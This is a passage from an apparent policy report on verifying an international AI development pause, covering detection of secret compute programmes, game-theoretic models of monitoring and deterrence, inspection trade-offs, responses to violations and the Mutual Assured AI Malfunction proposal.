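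The Biopreparat case shows that informants are valuable but can take years to appear. If each person on a secret project independently had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, a project with 1,000 staff would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure each year, and one with 100 staff would have about a 10 per cent chance. An organisation with 30,000 employees would produce about 30 informants a year (own arithmetic). Biopreparat operated for about 15 years before a senior insider defected, so the real rate in a closed and frightened society may be far lower. Many employees also knew only their own small part of the work.

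A treaty could encourage more people to come forward by offering safe channels, money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty would need another source of money, since a government caught cheating is unlikely to pay a fine. Baker and colleagues write that the chance of a leak depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who could expose it.

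Intelligence agencies can look for the same people from outside by following recruitment, payments and chip rentals. Intercepting a training run's data is less promising, because most of it never leaves the building. American and Soviet arms treaties from the 1970s onwards forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means, which are a state's own ways of watching another without its permission. An AI treaty could include the same rule.

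### Inspections on request

Inspectors have to visit a suspected site to prove that it houses an undeclared programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government determined to obstruct it.

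Inspectors can find a cluster of any size, but only if they know roughly where to look. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not yet entered into force, would let its inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Sensors near a suspected site could help confirm that machinery was running underground. Baker and colleagues suggest checking declared data centres for hidden rooms.

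Mistaken inspection requests can harm both sides. The host may have to show foreign inspectors a military site that has nothing to do with AI, and the accuser may reveal how it got its information. If the follower asked for an inspection after every rumour, the leader would probably suspect it of spying and start to obstruct visits. Requiring approval from an international judge might prevent abuse, but it would give a cheating state more time to move its chips.

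### How much several sources find together

Suppose the follower has a secret programme and the leader has three ways to discover it. In any year, chip records have a 20 per cent chance of revealing the programme, satellite images 30 per cent and informants 40 per cent. These figures are invented. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 66 per cent.

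But one government controls the chip records, the choice of site and what happens to employees who talk. If it is good at keeping secrets, all three sources may fail for the same reason. Suppose that happens half of the time, and that in the other half each source's chance of detecting the programme doubles, to 40, 60 and 80 per cent. Each source's average chance is the same as before, but the chance that at least one detects the programme falls to 48 per cent.

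| | Detected within one year | Detected within three years |
|---|---|---|
| The sources are independent | 66% | 96% |
| Good secrecy defeats all three half of the time | 48% | 50% |

The difference grows over time. In the first row, the leader gets a new chance each year. In the second, a programme that has survived for a year is probably one that none of the sources can detect, so waiting longer barely helps (own arithmetic). If the weaker sources found only programmes that informants would have exposed anyway, the combined figure for one year would be 40 per cent.

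Information from one source can also make another more useful. In Iraq, analysts used the defector's account to decide what to look for in satellite images, and inspectors used the images to decide where to go. An agency that pooled its information could do much better than the separate percentages imply, although a false tip could mislead everyone at once.

Combining sources can also reduce false alarms. Suppose there is one hidden site among 1,000 ordinary sites that use at least 10 megawatts. If satellite analysis has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the hidden site but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, inspectors have about 50 innocent sites to visit. If electricity records are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, visiting only the sites that both sources flag reduces the false alarms to two or three, but it also lowers the chance of catching the hidden site to 81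 per cent (own arithmetic). In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both sources would flag sites such as cryptocurrency mines.

### Better methods and smaller sites

MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, since many data centres don't train AI and a few companies control the supply of chips. But the number of chips needed for a dangerous system may keep falling. If better methods cut the computing required to a third each year, work that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 1.1 megawatts in two years. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. With both improvements, the figure would be about 0.4 megawatts (own arithmetic). A state that had only a hidden stock of old chips would benefit only from the better methods.

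A state can also split an undeclared programme across several small sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have as much computing power as one site with 10,000, but satellites would probably miss all ten. Training a model across separate sites is harder because the connections between them are slower, but developers are getting better at it. Koopmanschap and Barten add that, as hardware and training methods improve, the same amount of computing could run on consumer graphics cards, which their analysis doesn't cover.

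Spreading a programme across small sites also creates risks for the cheater. If each site had a 10 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the chance of finding at least one of the ten would be 65 per cent (own arithmetic), and one discovery might expose the rest. More sites also mean more deliveries and more people who know.

Research into better methods is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s. The MIRI draft, which Scher co-wrote, requires registration only for clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. A small team could therefore keep making the compute ceiling less effective without owning enough chips to have to register.

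### Monitoring research

Scher's paper, published in June, lists 28 measures that could help enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research. It doesn't say which research should be banned. Some of the measures are ready to use, others need years of development, and Scher thinks some may turn out to be undesirable. The main ones are:

| Activity | How inspectors would monitor it | Cost to privacy or open science |
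|---|---|---|
| Planning and publishing | Researchers register plans and submit results before publication | Delays, and less sharing of code in public |
| Writing code | An AI system reviews code and experiment records | Unpublished work could leak, and legitimate work could be flagged |
| Daily work at AI companies | Resident auditors and monitoring software on work devices | Constant surveillance of staff |
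| Training on declared chips | Inspectors review the code for new methods | Exposure of trade secrets |
| Using AI to do research | Software scans users' requests and the model's answers | Scanning of private conversations |
| Secret projects | Informants, interviews, search warrants and sting operations | A government could use the same powers against its critics |

Reviewing code on declared chips would partly address the problem of small teams. A method that works in a small experiment often fails at a larger scale, so a developer eventually needs a big cluster to test it. If all big clusters are declared, inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method when a developer tries to run it on one. They would miss a method tested on a large hidden cluster, and Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge.

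The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher roughly estimates it at tens of thousands, although a broad definition that included all software engineers would cover tens of millions. Making the research illegal would discourage many researchers even without monitoring. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. But a government that ordered its own scientists to continue could protect them from prosecution.

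The harm to science would depend heavily on where governments set the limits on research. University researchers might avoid whole subjects if they couldn't predict what an inspector would flag. Scher suggests protecting privacy by having automated systems do most of the checking and pass only suspicious cases to people. This would limit how much inspectors read, but researchers would still have to trust the system and whoever controlled it.

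The most intrusive measures would fall mainly on declared companies and known researchers, who are already the easiest to watch. Scher expects informants and traditional intelligence to work best against a secret government project. Informants also pose little threat to privacy, so governments could set up protected reporting channels for them without first agreeing to monitor every laboratory.

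## How much monitoring deters cheating, and how much states will accept

Monitoring can deter secret programmes without catching every one, as long as detection is likely enough that a government does better by keeping the agreement. But a state won't sign an agreement that costs more to police than it is worth. Gan works out the least monitoring that deters cheating and the most that states will accept, for both the leader and the follower.

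The payoffs are the same as in the prisoners' dilemma. A state gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. The two states first agree on a level of monitoring and pay for it, and then each decides whether to comply or cheat. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other state restarts its own programme, because it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. The cheater then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

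"In time" means within the response window, which is the period after a secret advance begins when the other side can still act before losing its strategic position. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart.

### The least that deters and the most that states will pay

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret advance. If exposure is equally likely at any moment, a cheater's chance of escaping notice for a window of *w* months is e^(−mw). Let T be the payoff from an unanswered secret advance, C the payoff from mutual restraint and R the payoff from a race. On average, cheating then pays

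e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

A state complies if this is no more than C, which gives the lower limit on monitoring:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] ÷ w.

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. The window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so *m* must be at least 0.032 a month. That gives a 32 per cent chance of exposing a secret advance before the follower catches up. Monitoring this weak would take about 31 months on average to detect one.

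This level of monitoring deters cheating because a cheater would gain only 0.7 by succeeding but lose 1.5 if caught. A secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a government that misjudged the odds, or wanted control more than Gan assumes, would probably succeed if it cheated. Cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring (own arithmetic).

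The upper limit comes from consent. Each state gains C − R, or 1.5, by pausing instead of racing, and won't pay more than that for monitoring:

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ cost per unit of monitoring.

Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27, so the most either state will pay for is a rate of 0.056 a month. Deterring cheating at the start costs each state 0.86, more than half of its gain of 1.5. In this example, then, the states can afford to make cheating unattractive, but even if both spent their full gain, a secret advance would still have about a 51 per cent chance of success (own arithmetic).

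An agreement is possible only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper limit, which here requires a window of at least 6.9 months. Even then, the two states are in a stag hunt, so monitoring makes mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning from what the leader has already done, and the rest comes from its own research. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn from the leader, so the last part of the catch-up depends on the follower's own research.

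Secret research gets faster the longer the pause lasts, because both states keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that begins a year into the pause therefore starts from the same point as one that begins immediately, but with twice the research capacity.

A simplified version of the model shows the effect. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then

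catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d,

where *d* is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month and *u* is the initial ratio of learned progress to the follower's own. A catch-up time of 12 months fits a *d* of 13 per cent and a *u* of 3.9. Doubling the follower's own research halves *u* and cuts the time to about 8.2 months (own arithmetic). The full model, in which research also speeds up along the way, gives 8.61.

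| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Gan puts the turning point at month 18.9, about halfway through his proposed 36-month pause. The leader's lead has not changed since the start, so a government watching only that lead would miss the problem.

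Under a fixed inspection standard, inspectors could also find cheating too late. Suppose the treaty requires them to discover cheating within a year, which is just soon enough if the cheating begins at the start. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 catches up in 8.61 months. If inspectors find its programme after ten months, they have met the standard, but the follower has already caught up.

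### What lengthens or shortens an agreement

| Change to Gan's example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| No change | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
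| The leader expects 55% of control in a race, not 50% | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |
| The states are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

After month 31.8, the leader's scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

Delays in responding to cheating shorten the agreement. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, the agreement ends about four months sooner. A treaty that required a long debate before any response could therefore undo much of the benefit of better inspections.

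Matched safety research makes cheating less attractive and makes both states willing to accept a higher cost of monitoring. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6.8 per cent while both states pause, and this raises the payoff from compliance to 2.6. The extra time remains as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring. Gan takes the size of the risk reduction from his simulation and applies it to a risk figure he chose, so the extra months are only a rough guide.

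Closer rivals need more monitoring. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, these two states could at least begin an agreement. If the states are also equal in capability, a cheater is ahead from the first day, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. Whether an agreement can work then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, an agreement can't work at Gan's prices.

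Unequal prospects in a race also give the follower more reason to cheat. If the leader expects to win 55 per cent of the control, for example, the follower gains less from pausing.

### When the two governments disagree about the risk

The amount of monitoring needed to deter a state from cheating depends on how dangerous it thinks its own secret programme would be. The table varies only the risk from a lone advance in Gan's example (own calculations, except for the 20 per cent row).

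| Estimated risk of a lone advance | Chance of timely detection needed | Shortest workable window | Agreement can last until about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 39% | 8.8 months | Month 11 |
| 20% | 32% | 6.9 months | Month 19 |
| 25% | 23% | 4.7 months | Month 29 |
| 30% | 12% | 2.25 months | Month 32 |

Above the 34 per cent threshold, no monitoring is needed to deter cheating. A fairly small change in the estimate can therefore help an agreement as much as halving the cost of inspection.

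When two governments disagree about the risk, monitoring must be strong enough to deter the more sceptical one. Suppose the leader puts the risk at 30 per cent and the follower puts it at 15 per cent. Monitoring designed for their average estimate, 22.5 per cent, would have a 28 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time. Deterring the follower takes a 39 per cent chance, so it would still gain by cheating (own arithmetic).

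Whether the agreement lasts also depends on which state is the sceptic. Gan assumes that a cheating leader always faces a 12-month window, so the agreement holds even if the leader puts the risk at 15 per cent. But if growing compute shortens the leader's window as well, and a lead worth 12 months of progress is decisive, the agreement with that same leader ends at about month 7 (this report's calculation).

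A government planning to cheat could endorse a high estimate of the risk, because a high joint estimate would seem to justify light monitoring. Inspectors should therefore base the level of monitoring on the lowest estimate that either government might privately hold, rather than on the one both have signed.

The shortest workable window depends on how dangerous the states think a mutual race would be. If both put the risk at 30 per cent instead of Gan's 40, the pause is worth less to them and the shortest workable window rises to 10.3 months. At 50 per cent, it falls to 4.9 months. Above about 53 per cent, the game becomes chicken and detection no longer deters cheating (own arithmetic).

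At the 80 per cent race risk from Gan's simulation, the threat to restart the race is believable only after safety research has made a race more survivable, and an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but states gain so little from the pause that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

### Which results depend on the chosen numbers

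The date of 18.9 months is the least reliable result because it depends on the values of survival and control and on the cost of monitoring, all of which Gan chose for illustration. The 32 per cent detection chance depends on the payoffs but not on the cost of monitoring. Raising the value of control from 4 to 8 increases the detection chance to 50 per cent (own arithmetic).

The shrinking window is a more robust result, appearing in every version in which the states start with a window. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating software engineering to surpassing all human scientists, the agreement lasts until month 19.1, almost the same date as before. The result requires compute to keep growing during the pause, which Gan treats as outside the states' control. A treaty that also stopped both sides from adding chips would remove the cause he identifies.

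Another weak point is the assumption that every cheater is equally likely to be exposed. The 48 per cent yearly chance of detection in the earlier example of three sources is an average, and it would deter every state except those best able to hide a programme. A government that knew its secrecy was good would expect to escape detection.

Gan also assumes that inspectors' findings are always true and visible to everyone. He expects false findings to make agreements harder. Repeated renewals could make agreements easier, because a state that cheated would lose the benefits of future cooperation.

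### What monitoring reveals besides cheating

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that exposing secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. They call this the transparency-security trade-off, because enough access to prove compliance may also reveal secrets a rival can exploit.

In the model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. In each round, the watcher offers to settle their disputes or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm. Admitting inspectors makes secret arming easier to detect, but it can also improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict.

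An agreement based on inspections therefore works only if inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping its side of the bargain. If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe, no agreement can work. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both states can arm.

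In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections exposed nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because states could safely let inspectors see more. The model treats the budget for inspections as negligible beside the cost of an arms race, whereas Gan's agreements fail because monitoring becomes too expensive. If Coe and Vaynman are right, cheaper monitoring will help much less than Gan's figures suggest unless it also reveals less.

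We can roughly extend Gan's example to include the secrets that inspections expose. His agreement can't start if a unit of monitoring costs more than 47, and he assumes it costs 27. A state would therefore refuse to sign if it valued its exposed secrets at three-quarters of the cost of the inspections. Inspections could also make cheating more rewarding. If learning about the leader raised the follower's payoff for a successful secret advance from 3.2 to 3.6, the shortest workable window would rise to 9.9 months and the agreement would fail at about month 7 (own arithmetic).

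### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had ended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions were lifted. It kept obstructing inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute mainly to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was supporting his opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They also needed to question the security office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and was also in charge of his bodyguards. American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt.

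Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is a strong claim about a decision with many causes. The trade-off itself is better supported, because recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain resisted inspections. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were at a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. If France found out, it might stop trusting Britain's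 promise to defend it against Germany.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they couldn't accept such inspections on their own territory either. The two sides then designed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor at the gate would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. In 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, even though American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

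The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off may have caused less of that spending, since a government that doesn't want an agreement can always cite its secrets as an excuse. The missile treaty is the most useful case for AI because the same rivals failed with one kind of inspection and succeeded with another.

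### Where AI fits among other technologies

Some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see. The comparison covers 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

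| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to see which they are making. States accept this because the plants are few and separate from the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they didn't mention any danger to the country's other defences.

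Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right box the "dead zone", where inspectors need extensive access and that access exposes a great deal. It contains five of the 29 cases. The only agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Monitors need to know what a site is used for as well as where it is, as the history of missile limits shows. An attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe note that American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the United States couldn't distinguish the missile force from the space programme because both used the same rockets and launch pads. Agreement became easier once the missiles moved off these shared pads into underground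 silos. Large data centres pose the same problem, because locating one doesn't reveal what it is used for.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because a military system may look identical to a civilian one unless inspectors examine its inner workings, and because both armies and businesses are adopting AI for many purposes. They expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges" and suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards might be tolerable for a drone attack, but it would be useless against an irreversible catastrophe.

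Their forecast is less decisive for a limit on training. A compute ceiling would cover civilian and military training alike, so inspectors would have to distinguish large training runs from ordinary use of the same chips, rather than military training from civilian. Compute accounting may eventually make that possible. AI would then be closer to warships and aircraft, for which states have agreed on restricted inspections. The comparison also can't test a chip treaty directly, because it leaves out components such as microprocessors. AI's wide use remains a problem, since a data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an air force at once, and its owner would have reasons to keep inspectors away from all of them.

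### Can inspectors check without learning secrets?

The sensor at the Soviet missile factory supports the argument that better technology can ease the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on technology and arms control, calls the quality such technology needs "demonstrable control". The two states must be able to limit what a device collects, and the inspected state must be able to confirm that the limit works. For nuclear warheads, researchers have developed information barriers, which withhold sensitive measurements, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects match without revealing their physical characteristics.

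The proposed gateway would apply the same idea to AI by giving inspectors only hashes of a data centre's traffic. This would probably ease the trade-off considerably at declared sites, but it depends on a neutral data centre that nobody has built. Proving that a device collects only what the parties agreed may also require its maker to reveal how it works.

Encryption also can't protect information that the agreement requires states to disclose. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* gives the example of military bases: a state that discloses their locations for inspection also gives its rival a list of targets. A register of data centres would do the same, and the number of chips at each would show which to attack first.

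Undeclared sites are harder still because they have no gateway, so inspectors must go inside. The host could cover unrelated equipment and restrict the inspectors' route, as arms treaties have allowed, but each restriction would also give a cheating state somewhere to hide its chips.

The amount of access that monitoring requires depends partly on the compute limit the parties choose. States could monitor a high limit largely with satellites they already use, which would expose nothing new, but for a low limit inspectors would have to enter ordinary-looking buildings. A government that thinks the danger begins at low levels of compute will therefore have to ask its rival for more access and offer the same in return.

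## Responding to a violation: restarting, sanctions and sabotage

Suppose inspectors find 5,000 unregistered AI chips in a warehouse in the follower's territory. The chips might belong to a secret state programme, a smuggler or a company that forgot to register them. The leader needs to know whose they are before it responds, but a long investigation would give a cheating follower time to finish its work.

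The MIRI draft treaty has a procedure for such cases. Scher and colleagues adapted it from the Chemical Weapons Convention but cut the time limit for an explanation from ten days to five because digital work moves quickly.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A state informs the accused state, the technical body's director-general and the Executive Council | None set |
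| Acknowledgement | The accused state confirms that it has received the complaint | 36 hours |
| Explanation | The accused state clarifies the facts | 5 days |
| Review | The Council shares what it knows, arranges closed technical sessions or calls an inspection | None set |
| Inspection | The accused state opens the site; until then, others may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave | 24 hours after the call |
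| Response | The Council can demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" | None set |

The draft has a separate article on Protective Actions. In their overview, Scher and colleagues say members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use other means to disrupt the development of superintelligence.

If the Council acted at once, inspectors could enter the site about six days after the complaint. In that time, a hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could complete two training runs at the draft's ceiling (own arithmetic). Losing a week matters little in Gan's example, where the follower needs a year to catch up. The review is more dangerous than this delay because it has no deadline, so a state hiding a violation could prolong it by repeatedly requesting more technical sessions.

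### Who decides that a state has cheated

The Executive Council needs consensus to order an inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. If a finding of violation also requires consensus, the accused could block that too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it within 12 hours. Under a similar rule for AI, an inspection would go ahead unless both governments objected.

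The draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both governments everything the technical body collects. Each government also runs its own intelligence effort, so a state that couldn't get a verdict would still have evidence to act on alone. Other countries would then have to choose between the two rivals' accounts, and the accused state could claim that the response was the real violation.

Taking the case to the UN Security Council would not help against the leader or the follower. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise force. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such a decision, even one about their own conduct. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. They can also use the veto to protect another country. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate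 of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended their work. The Council could probably enforce an AI treaty against a small country that all five wanted to stop.

Governments could make the verdict less political by stating in the treaty which measurable facts count as a violation. They would then only have to argue about how to respond.

### False accusations and missed violations

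Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of each error in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or they might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late to respond.

How sure a state should be before it restarts its own programme depends on how much it would lose from each possible error. In Gan's example, a state that restarts against a real cheater gets 1.0 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.4. If the rival was complying, the restart sets off a race and both states fall from 2.5 to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. The state should therefore restart only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that the rival is cheating. If it valued control twice as highly, 57 per cent would be enough (own arithmetic),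 so the government most afraid of losing control may act on the weakest evidence.

A single alarm may not provide enough certainty. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the follower is cheating. The leader's monitoring detects 80 per cent of cheaters but raises a false alarm against 5 per cent of honest states. One alarm raises the chance of cheating to 64 per cent, and a second from an equally accurate, independent source raises it to 97 per cent (own arithmetic).

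This is a good reason to allow a few days for an explanation and an inspection. A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence than a second alarm, because the state may be protecting other secrets, as Iraq was.

### Choosing a penalty

| Response | Speed | Credibility | Harm to the state that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume its own development | Weeks or months | High if racing is better than waiting | A greater risk of catastrophe, which everyone shares |
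| Cut off chip supplies | Days to order, months to take effect | High for a state that controls the supply | Lost sales and possible retaliation |
| Economic sanctions | Months or years | High against a small economy, low against a major trading partner | Lost trade |
| Sabotage | Hours to months | Uncertain, because it may fail | Retaliation, possibly war |

Cutting off chip supplies stops a cheater from expanding but leaves it with every chip it already has. If its computing power would otherwise double every six months, as Gan assumes, then after a year of complete embargo it would have a quarter of the computing power it would have had without one (own arithmetic). Smuggling would reduce the effect. The leader and its allies could use this penalty more easily than the follower, since they control most of the chip supply.

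Sanctions alone are unlikely to deter a major power. If a cheater has a 32 per cent chance of being caught, and sanctions would hurt it without stopping its programme, they would have to reduce its payoff by 2.2 to deter it. That is nearly as much as the 2.5 it gets from the whole agreement (own arithmetic from Gan's figures).

A response that ends the secret programme can be milder, but it may have to work more often:

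| What follows discovery | Cheater's payoff | How often this must happen to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Both states race | 1.0 | 32% |
| The programme ends and the pause resumes | 1.9 | 54% |
| The same, with a penalty that costs the cheater 0.8 | 1.1 | 33% |

(Own arithmetic. In the second row, the cheater loses only what it spent on development.)

The second response is far better for the other state than a race, because its payoff returns to 2.5. But it requires more monitoring than either state would buy at Gan's prices. The third response requires hardly more monitoring than threatening a race. The other state would demand that the cheater shut down its programme and accept a penalty, and would threaten to restart its own programme if the cheater refused. The cheater would slightly prefer to accept, which is worth 1.1 to it, than to race, which is worth 1.0. If the penalty were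 above 0.9, it would prefer the race.

Such a settlement could include the MIRI draft's milder responses, which are closer monitoring and giving up chips. But the cheater would still keep whatever its engineers had learned, and inspectors would have to confirm that the programme had ended.

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to work

Restarting is little use to a state that is too far behind to catch up. It may try to stop its rival's project instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence based on this possibility, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang is a technology executive. Their argument has four steps:

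1. A state starts a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival whether the project succeeds or its makers lose control of it.
3. The rivals prepare to disable the project before it is finished, and let the state know.
4. The state expects to lose the project, so it holds back.

This is deterrence by denial, in which a state holds back because it expects to fail. Nuclear deterrence works mainly by threatening punishment, so an attacker expects a devastating reply even if its attack succeeds.

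Rivals must be able to recognise a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Spies or inspectors would have to distinguish such a project from a data centre only running a chatbot.

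The response would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side a chance to back down:

1. Spying on the project
2. Covert sabotage that slows it down
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but they suggest ways to keep a limited attack from starting a war. States would explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. Inspections would help them avoid attacking ordinary services. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied. Joint off-switches could let states halt a project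 together.

States would also agree not to fortify their data centres. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

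Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position, with or without a treaty. They expect a rival to disable any project whose risk it considers unacceptable, so the most worried rival would in effect set the limit. If the leader's experts put the risk at 2 per cent and the follower's put it at 20 per cent, the follower might attack a project that the leader sincerely considered safe. A joint assessment could make such an attack less likely.

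### Can rivals recognise the danger in time?

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as obvious as the start of a nuclear attack, because a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack in response. David Abecassis makes the same objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. He adds that automated research is a very late place to draw the line, since it might lead to superintelligence before anyone could respond.

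In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most projections put months or years between those two points. They also argue that a deterrent can be vague, as long as governments keep discussing what they would not tolerate. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals appear unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory had automated its research.

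Arnold doubts that rivals can observe enough of each other's AI progress. Counting chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones. Rivals would also have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing frontier models, and a breakthrough might come too suddenly for spies to report it. Spying to measure a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its technology. If each state expects the other to strike as soon as it sees a breakthrough, both have a reason to strike first.

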